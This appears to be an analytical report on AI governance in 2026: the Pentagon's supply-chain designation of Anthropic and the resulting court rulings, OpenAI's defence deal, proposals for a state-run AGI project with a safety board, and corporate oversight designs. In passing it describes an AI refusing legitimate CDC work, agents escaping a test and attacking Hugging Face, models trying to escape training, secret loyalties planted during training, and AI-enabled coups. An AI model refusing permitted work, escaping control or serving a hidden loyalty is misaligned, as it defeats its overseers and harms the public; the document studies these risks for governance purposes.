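| Lever | What the government can do | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement | Choose its suppliers and insist on its own terms | Cannot make a company sell, or punish it for its opinions |
| Supply-chain designation under Section 3252 | Keep an adversary's products out of national-security systems | Does not reach other agencies or contractors' unrelated business |
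| Supply-chain designation under Section 4713 | Keep a product out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for the department | Cannot make a company supply or change its product |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defence orders and put them ahead of other customers' | Unclear whether it can make a company drop its terms or retrain a model |

Procurement is the least controversial of these. Anthropic never claimed a right to keep its contract, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. But as a large buyer, the department can still put heavy pressure on the industry by insisting on the same clause in every AI contract, since a developer must then accept it or give up the military market.

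A designation goes further because it also bars the department's contractors from using the excluded product in work covered by the ban, even if they think it is the best one available. But a designation only excludes products, so it does not give the government access to a model that a company will not sell.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of these powers that could force a sale. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president direct industrial production to national defence. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a Claude without the two limits. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. That reply would have been strong, because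 the usage policy did not change how the model worked. An order to train a new model without safeguards would be much harder to defend as an order for an existing product. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act applied.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the designation under Section 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. Lin suspended them all on 26 March. In Washington, it challenged a designation under Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department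 obtained AI during an active military conflict.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and argued that it could no longer trust the company not to tamper with new ones. Lin also found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She noted that Michael, in his memorandum, blamed the increased risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

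The D.C. Circuit ruled differently on 25 September, by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would train a future model to refuse military work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant to Section 4713's definition.

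The fear had some basis. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody accused Anthropic of malice, but a refusal like that could be dangerous in a battle. However, the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so it has a good chance of finding such refusals first.

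The majority's reading of "manipulate" also covers much ordinary software. National Law Review gives the example of a supplier that can cut off customers who do not pay. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems stronger, because the words around "manipulate" describe hostile acts such as sabotage and extracting data.

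The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that the department had done business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. The timing gives this view some support, because Hegseth tied his ultimatum to a contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. But a contract dispute does not explain why he told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of the company, fits those orders better.

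Both rulings still stood at the start of December 2026. Lin's removed the ban across the federal government and the order barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, but the department can still exclude Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not appear to have answered yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

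### The argument for elected control

Supporters of the department think a company should have no say in how the military uses a lawful tool. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use military force.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses of a tool the military relies on takes part of that decision for itself.
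3. Voters cannot remove the supplier's executives.
4. The military should therefore insist on tools it can use for every lawful purpose.

Anthropic accepted the first premise in a statement on 5 March, writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The third premise is true, and a trust that elects directors does not give voters a say either.

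The dispute is over the second premise. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with it. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for an executive's permission in the middle of an operation.

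But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The government can also refuse to sign a contract that contains a limit it doesn't want, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The second premise would be much stronger if Claude were the only model that could do the job.

The department has also exaggerated what Anthropic refused. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. By Lin's account, only the two limits remained in dispute. Michael may have been thinking of older terms, or reading the ban on autonomous warfare very broadly.

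### The argument for refusing a sale

Anthropic's supporters begin with the ordinary freedom to do business:

1. A company may refuse to sell a product, or sell it only on certain terms, if the buyer is free to go elsewhere.
2. AI makes some dangerous uses practical before lawmakers have decided whether to allow them.
3. A supplier's refusal can slow those uses down and alert the public to them.
4. The government should therefore accept the refusal and not punish the company for it.

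Surveillance best illustrates the second premise. Suppose an agency lawfully holds records on a million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile of her habits and opinions. At 2,000 working hours a year, profiling everyone would take 500 analysts a full year. The cost alone would probably prevent it. If an AI model could do the same work over a weekend, the agency could profile everyone without breaking any law that had restrained it before.

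The case for the limit on autonomous weapons depends more on Claude's reliability. An aircraft maker that warns against flying above a certain height is giving technical advice, even though it restricts the air force. Anthropic knows much about how its models fail, so its judgment deserves some weight. But the department knows more about combat, and it might reasonably accept a risk of error that a software company would not. A limit based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough.

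The third premise is weaker. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from buying a different model for the same purpose. It did attract attention, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions 15 outside briefs filed in the Washington case. Supporters included former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. But publicity does little to check programmes the government keeps secret.

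A right to refuse also protects refusals that Anthropic's supporters would dislike. For example, the owner of a leading developer might sympathise with a hostile state and forbid the Pentagon to use his model to defend an ally which that state had invaded. He would be exercising the same right as Amodei. People who defend Anthropic therefore need to defend the right to refuse even when the reasons are bad, which is much easier to accept when suppliers compete.

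The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government can reject Anthropic's terms because it answers to voters, and Anthropic can reject the government's terms because it owns its product. Neither argument justifies punishing a company for refusing. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Congress could also pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that elected officials set the limits and every supplier works under the same rules.

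### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over safety terms, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide the department with AI. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have changed which company supplied the military more than what the military could do.

According to Amodei, OpenAI presented a "safety layer" as part of the deal. In a leaked memo to his staff, he called it "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the department claimed about the issue was false. He wrote the memo within hours of losing a customer to OpenAI, and he later apologised for it. But OpenAI probably did accept the department's main demand. According to TechInformed, Anthropic said the department would contract only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use", which matches Hegseth's January order.

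A technical safeguard might restrain the military more than Anthropic's contract terms did, because it could block a request instead of relying on officers to follow a policy. It would also be more vulnerable under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. If training a model to refuse some tasks can make its supplier a supply-chain risk, software that blocks those tasks might too, and OpenAI would then keep its safeguards only as long as the department tolerated them.

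Nothing public shows whether the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the agreement. Without a published definition of a safety issue, managers could treat a military contract as a commercial matter even if it allows new and dangerous uses of a model the committee has already approved. The announcement came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, although OpenAI may have been negotiating for much longer. A committee of part-time directors would need to see such a contract before anyone signed it, because cancelling it later could bring the same threats that Anthropic faced.

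### How far a private limit can hold

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer restrict the department and may not have restricted it much even while the company was a supplier. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it had to trust the department to follow the policy. The company could decide whether to sign a new contract, but it had very little control over how a model was used after delivery.

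Anthropic kept refusing partly because it could withstand the consequences. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and Lin's March order had blocked the most damaging measures within a month. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had reportedly begun deploying it. A small startup with one large defence contractor as its main customer would probably have given in before any court ruled.

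The case partly answers the fear that private developers will become too powerful for elected governments to restrain. In 2026 the government could shut a leading developer out of a large market in an afternoon, even if a court later reversed part of the decision. But the government got what it wanted by replacing Claude, and it might not be able to replace a superintelligence that only one company had built. Officials would then have to accept the company's terms or force it to supply the system. Hegseth was already considering compelling Anthropic to supply Claude when he had other suppliers.

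People who hope that a careful company will restrain a reckless government have more reason to worry. The Pentagon could escape a contractual limit by switching suppliers. A developer could make a limit harder to escape by training its model to refuse, but the D.C. Circuit has now allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier for fear of such refusals. If officials obtained the model weights, they could probably train the refusals away, as could anyone who stole the weights. Until then, the developer's unelected executives would hold something close to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking.

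## The proposal for a government-run project

If a government cannot make a company supply superintelligence on acceptable terms, it could take charge of the work itself. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The U.S. government had not set up such a program by December 2026.

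People who talk about a state project can mean very different things by it.

| | Full nationalisation | Contractor model | Partial state direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who employs the researchers | The government | Companies or universities under federal contract | Companies |
| Who decides what to train | Officials | Officials, through the contract | The company, except where the state has reserved a say |
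| Who profits from sales | The treasury | Contractors, as far as the contract allows | Shareholders, perhaps including the state |
| Existing example | The Naval Research Laboratory | The nuclear weapons laboratories | US Steel, where the government's "golden share" lets it veto some decisions |

The government might be able to create a monopoly without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts, and could then reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic would still exist and keep their shareholders and boards, but the boards would have little left to decide. She adds that it is disputed whether the Act allows this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

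### Merged companies and allied states

Aschenbrenner favours the contractor model. In *Situational Awareness* he expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where officials would vet them, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

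He also wants two groups of foreign partners. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would pool their talent and supply chains with America's, and would provide some check on how America used the resulting superintelligence. A wider group, including countries that are not democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with it. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

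His model for the close alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to develop the atomic bomb together and not to use it without each other's consent. The precedent is discouraging because in 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. An ally asked to hand over its best researchers would have good reason to demand a public treaty first.

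Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own a national project. They concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The department would partner with the AI companies, with support from intelligence and military agencies.

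The government would struggle to pay for all this alone. When Harris and Harris wrote, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure national project would cost much more per year. Harris and Harris therefore want private investors to keep paying to improve the models and to earn money from any version the project judges safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research into controlling the AI, which investors have less reason to fund.

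Private investment would fund the project but bring back part of the problem it was meant to solve, because investors would still earn more if the project sold a model sooner. They could no longer dismiss a cautious manager, but they could threaten to withhold the next year's funding, as a superstakeholder does to put pressure on a company's board.

### Who would give the orders

Harris and Harris look to the nuclear chain of command for ideas. They point out that the president does not personally make every launch decision, because in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers have authority to launch, subject to further checks. An AI project would similarly have to decide which choices its operators could make immediately, which needed several people's independent approval, and which belonged to an elected official. They leave most of these questions open.

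They are firmer about information. They want overseers to talk constantly and directly to the technical staff, because dozens of people told them that some companies use their policy teams to filter what the government learns. They also want to forbid anyone from consulting a highly persuasive model alone, in case it talks that person into something.

Hastings-Woodhouse goes into more detail. She takes no position on whether centralising AI development is wise, and asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with powers set by an act of Congress. Before a model could move to its next stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence that going ahead was safe. The board would need a supermajority to approve each of these steps:

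- Starting the main training run.
- Moving from that run to the later training that refines the model's behaviour.
- Using the model inside the project, for example to speed up research.
- Giving it access to more systems, data or computing power.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee clearly has the right to halt a release, but its power over training and internal use is uncertain. A board like this would have authority over both.

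Her rules for an emergency would also have changed what happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue after a warning. Under them, a junior engineer who sees a model trying to escape its training environment at two in the morning tells a designated colleague, who halts the run. That colleague has had no contact with the model, so it cannot have manipulated him. Within about an hour, the engineer explains her concern to the project's internal auditors and to a separate team that estimates risk. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume the run. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same designated colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection through which to shut it down.

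Staff would also have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time the computing power used in training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent reports could go through a system like CRITIC, which the government created for intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An employee who disagreed with the leadership could take the dispute to a panel anonymously, with a representative arguing the case.

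The board's independence would depend heavily on how its members were appointed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, four of the five would have to agree, so no party's members could approve a dangerous step alone. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject. The AI board would need binding powers, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors.

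She acknowledges a gap in her design. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, and elected leaders and their advisers would decide what to do with it. A model that obeyed every instruction might pass the board's tests, and a president could then use it against his opponents.

### The Manhattan Project as an institution

The Manhattan Project is the usual comparison for a state AI project, but the United States has run its nuclear weapons programme in more than one way. The Army ran it during the Second World War, and a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in 1947.

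| | Manhattan Project | Atomic Energy Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day-to-day command | General Leslie Groves of the Army, under a small committee | Five civilian commissioners whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed |
| Who did the work | Companies such as DuPont, and universities | Mostly contractors, as before |
| Who could order an attack | Air commanders under a standing order, until Truman required his own approval | The president |
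| What Congress knew | A few leaders knew the purpose | A joint committee had a legal right to full information |
| Scientists' formal role | Advice | Advice |

President Truman at first had only loose control over the use of the atomic bomb. An order of 25 July 1945 let commanders drop further bombs on Japan as they became ready, and Truman stopped this only on 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki. The Manhattan Project had moved quickly, and two bombs had been dropped before he reserved the decision to use them for himself.

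Aschenbrenner writes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and he does not want to repeat that. He is right about Truman, who learned the details only after becoming president. But Roosevelt's previous vice president, Henry Wallace, belonged to the small group that set the project's policy, and a few congressional leaders learned its purpose in 1944 because the Army needed their help to fund it. Oversight therefore depended on whom the president and the Army chose to tell.

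Scientists had little power to object. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy in 1945, heard from a panel of four physicists who were not full members. Other scientists on the project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering acceptable terms of surrender, but the petition went through official channels and never reached Truman. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 because he had learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the work continued.

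The Atomic Energy Commission had better oversight, but the president could still overrule it. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. He may have been right, since the Soviet Union was working on the same weapon. Either way, the episode shows why Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a board whose votes are binding.

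In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings that examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A private company can dismiss a critic, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in 2026, but the critic can usually find work at a competitor. If the only frontier project were secret, a critic who lost clearance would lose access to the field.

The commission also had to promote civilian nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress came to see this as a conflict of interest and split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. An energy secretary would face the same conflict if told both to beat China to superintelligence and to decide when to stop.

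The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in several ways that matter for control. The Army began with almost no nuclear industry to take over, while an AI project would start with companies that already have customers, shareholders and models in use. Bombs also need uranium or plutonium, which officials can weigh and lock up. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most didn't know what they were making, so they could not have refused to help, but the project still depended on their labour. An AI project that had automated its own research might need only a handful of people.

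### Would a government project be safer?

The best argument for a state project is security. Intelligence agencies can vet staff and watch for spies. The specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted also thought that passive defence would fail and that a project would have to disrupt its adversaries' operations from the beginning, which a company cannot lawfully do. American agencies also cannot spy on American companies the way China does, so China may know more than the US government about an American developer's latest model. A state project would at least let the government know what was happening in its own laboratory.

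The project would also concentrate computers and research in one place. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that spreading the computers over several states would not work, because the links between the sites would be too easy to attack. A single theft could give a rival the discoveries of every American company, and a single act of sabotage could stop the project for months.

Ending the rivalry between American companies would remove one temptation to cut corners. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the project could then follow a single rule for when to stop.

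A merger would also leave fewer organisations able to make a fatal mistake. Suppose that *n* developers each have a probability *p* of losing control of a superintelligence, that their failures are independent, and that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five developers each carried a 4% risk (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 18%. On these assumptions, a single project would be safer even if it were four times as dangerous as any one company.

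The assumptions favour the merger, though. If the companies all use similar training methods, their failures are not independent, and merging them would remove less risk than the formula suggests. One company's failure also might not be fatal if other developers had models good enough to contain the damage, whereas a single project would have no comparable developer to help it. The case for merging is therefore strongest if the world could not recover from the first serious accident, and much weaker if it would have a chance to respond.

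The main advantage of private companies over a government-run project is that outsiders can scrutinize them more easily. Almost everything the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the victim, two outside research groups, a state attorney general's lawsuit and OpenAI's own reports. Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's directors. If the same agents had escaped from a classified federal laboratory, officials could have kept most of what happened secret, and California would have found it very hard to sue.

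A government project would have different overseers. Most federal departments already have an inspector general, an official who can demand records, subpoena evidence and protect whistleblowers. The Defense Department must send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a special inspector general with technical staff for an AI project, because the existing offices probably lack the expertise. This official could be more powerful than OpenAI's part-time committee. But the public would see only a censored version of the findings, and overseers who depend on the government for their information and clearances can become reluctant to embarrass it.

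A national project might also speed up the race with China. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not hide the project's electricity use, so China would know about it from the start. Harris and Harris expect China to accelerate its own work and try to sabotage America's, which could in theory lead to war. But they doubt that China could try much harder than it already does, and they expect sabotage even if development stays private. Their reply is fair about China's effort, but less so about how threatened China would feel. Chinese leaders can interpret a company's new model as a product, but they would find it much harder to see a secret American programme, run with the intelligence agencies, as anything but a weapon.

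The government seems better placed than private companies to protect superintelligence from theft and end the domestic race, but worse placed to let outsiders see its mistakes. Whether it would control a superintelligence better is almost unknown, since the same researchers would probably use the same methods.

### AI-enabled coups

Either a private developer or a state project could give a small group the means to seize power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, examined this danger with colleagues in 2025. He argues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can now restrain rulers by refusing orders.

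Davidson identifies three routes to power, as summarised in Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025):

- In a military coup, plotters turn the AI systems of an existing army against the government.
- A private group builds its own armed force, controlled by AI.
- An elected leader uses AI to dismantle the courts, legislature and other checks on his power.

AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people whose help it needs. If a coup needs 100 people, and each would independently agree to help with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 77%. Real people influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the change.

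AI could help someone seize power in three ways. The simplest is for it to openly obey one person instead of an institution or the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could keep AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones, who may waver. Second, a plotter might give a model a secret loyalty during training. The model would behave normally for its users until it had a chance to help the plotter, and it might pass the loyalty on if developers used it to build later models. Third, a small group could keep the most capable model to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the next model before anyone outside knows what it can do, and begins to use it for himself.

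A president and a company's chief executive would have different advantages. The president already commands the armed forces and can present an order as lawful, so he needs obedient AI in the army and the civil service more than he needs secrecy. The chief executive has no army, but his staff train the models, so he can more easily hide a loyalty in them or keep a capability to himself. The president also needs the company's models, and the chief executive needs armed force. A government that buys models from several companies can compare them, and a company that wants to arm itself has to worry about the police.

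A merged state project would remove much of that separation. Its leader might have both the best model and direct access to the military, and no competitor would have a comparable system to detect or resist a plot. A coup by a company's chief executive would be less likely, but a takeover from inside the government would be easier unless Congress divided authority over the project before the project succeeded.

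There are good reasons to doubt the danger of an AI-enabled coup. No one has carried one out, and current AI systems cannot replace an army or a civil service. A plotter would also need AI that reliably obeyed him. In July 2026 OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test, though a few of them refused to join the attack. An executive who relied on such systems for a coup would be taking a considerable risk. Coups become a serious danger only if researchers make AI much more controllable, so a project that learned to control AI could also make a coup easier. AI could also help defend a government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance might expose people who were planning a coup, although an elected leader planning his own would control the surveillance.

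The defences apply to both companies and governments. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let independent experts search for hidden loyalties, and give Congress and the courts access to models as capable as the executive's. A public agency would need more than one supplier for those models, because a secret loyalty in one model might exist in every copy.

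### The administration's position in late 2026

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force resembles a committee more than Aschenbrenner's project, despite its name. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The name therefore covers AI in general, including the chatbots people already use. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not work as a research laboratory.

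Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a hostile party. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

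The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. Cybernews, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that its charter also requires it to review how companies report breaches and to suggest better federal responses "under existing authorities". These tasks do not give Clayton power to approve a training run or halt a release. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, who by 20 November was Stephen Miller, so it lacks the independence that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for a board.

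Its purpose is also different. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." A Justice Department task force announced on 5 November is a contact point for Clayton's task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department group's duties include advising on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Trump did say on 20 November that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

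The Trump administration has not taken over any frontier AI developer, but it has bought stakes in private companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The largest investment is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The government has usually bought such stakes during a war or crisis and with Congress's approval, but this administration did not seek that approval. Tad DeHaven of Cato objects that the government should act as a referee, and that owning part of a company gives it a reason to favour that company.

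*'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump was exploring stakes in AI companies by June. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) mentions a July report that Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and thought its competitors should contribute a similar share to a public fund. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 5% would be worth about $43 billion. The public would get some of the profits, but as a shareholder, the government would also lose money whenever its regulators delayed a model.

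Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows that the state can influence a company without owning any of it. In November its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after his departure. Mint reported claims that the White House had lobbied intensely for his return, and Trump said publicly that he "felt very strongly about it". The board was formally free to choose someone else. Like OpenAI's board in 2023, it took back the chief executive it had begun to replace, but this time at least some of the pressure came from the president.

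The government partly directs AI developers, with few rules. The president can reward or punish a developer through investments, contracts and public pressure, but nobody in government has a clear duty to check whether its models are safe. A developer may therefore face no penalty for running a dangerous test, even though the president can punish it for refusing a favour.

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November's elections, and WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* predicts tougher rules for AI companies, even if Trump stalls a federal crackdown. The new Congress could pass the law that a binding safety board would need, but Trump could veto it. He could try to use the Defense Production Act to start a national project without Congress, and the project would then begin with only the safeguards he chose.

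## Proposals to keep private control under outside supervision

A government can supervise an AI company without running it, as it does with banks and airlines. This works only if someone outside management hears about a danger in time, someone has the authority to order a stop, and refusing the order would hurt the company more than obeying it. Most of the proposals do more to share information than to give anyone the power to act on it.

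### A safety committee that the law requires

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI startup's board. Listed companies already have board committees for audits, executive pay and nominations, and Fan and Nguyen think AI safety should have one too. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They would recommend safety rules to the full board, hold managers to those rules and require regular audits. The startup investors' trade association could keep a list of candidates.

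Such a committee would be well informed, but Fan and Nguyen don't give it the right to halt a model. If the other directors rejected its advice, its members could only argue or resign. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger legal right and has reportedly delayed two models, but managers still decide first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

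A better design might give a safety committee powers like those of a corporate audit committee. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress made the audit committees of listed companies directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. They must also have a way to receive employees' complaints about accounting. A safety committee with similar powers could choose its own evaluators, and an engineer who saw an AI agent escape could report it to the directors without going through her manager. The committee should also decide when work resumes after an accident. Not For Private Gain (2026) includes that decision among those for which OpenAI's nonprofit is accountable.

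State corporate law is a weak place to put the requirement, because a company follows the corporate law of the state where it incorporates, wherever it does business. A founder who disliked Delaware's rule could move the company's incorporation to another state, as Musk moved SpaceX's from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A federal rule for every company that trains models above a certain size would be harder to avoid. Even under a federal rule, Mark Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace directors who opposed him, unless the law protected their seats.

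### Should the law require aligned structuring?

Weiss asks whether governments should encourage or require other startups to copy the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. He uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide control and profits so that the public interest comes first. He would support them as public policy only if they improved a company's decisions without depriving it of so much money and talent that society lost useful technology. He concludes that they can meet both conditions in particular companies, but not reliably.

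Besides outside control and special legal forms, he examines caps on investors' profits. A cap has little effect on a technology company that invests mainly to get early access to a model, or that earns its money by selling computing power to the startup. It can also discourage useful risks. Suppose an investor's stake is worth $90 million and a cap limits her to $100 million. A year of safety research has an equal chance of raising the stake's value to $140 million or lowering it to $70 million. Without the cap, she would support the research because her average outcome would be $105 million, but the cap lowers that average to $85 million, so she opposes it.

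By the same arithmetic, she would oppose a reckless product launch with those odds, so a cap can also help. Weiss's objection is strongest where safety work is expensive and its benefits come only much later.

Aligned structures also have drawbacks for the startup. Venture investors usually want a say in when a company is sold, and may pay less for their shares if a trust can block the sale. Founders may be reluctant to spend years on a company that outsiders could take from them over a debatable safety question. OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums anyway, but Weiss thinks startups with famous founders can get terms that others can't. These drawbacks are a good argument against imposing the structure on every AI startup, but a much weaker one against requiring it of the few companies that train frontier models, since most of them have no trouble attracting investors.

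Weiss also points out that an ordinary corporation can give chosen shareholders a contractual veto over particular safety decisions. A foundation could hold such a veto without controlling the rest of the business. If managers ignored it, the foundation could sue for breach of contract, which would be easier to prove than a failure to give humanity's interests enough weight. Other shareholders might challenge the contract, but Weiss expects most challenges to fail. The foundation would still need enough technical knowledge to use its veto well, and enough independence to withstand the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

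### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to spread ownership much more widely. His plan keeps development in private companies but makes them easier for the world to buy into and harder for one government to seize. In the version with a single American company, it would work like this:

1. The company sells shares to the public. People, investment funds and governments all over the world buy them, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one foreign country.
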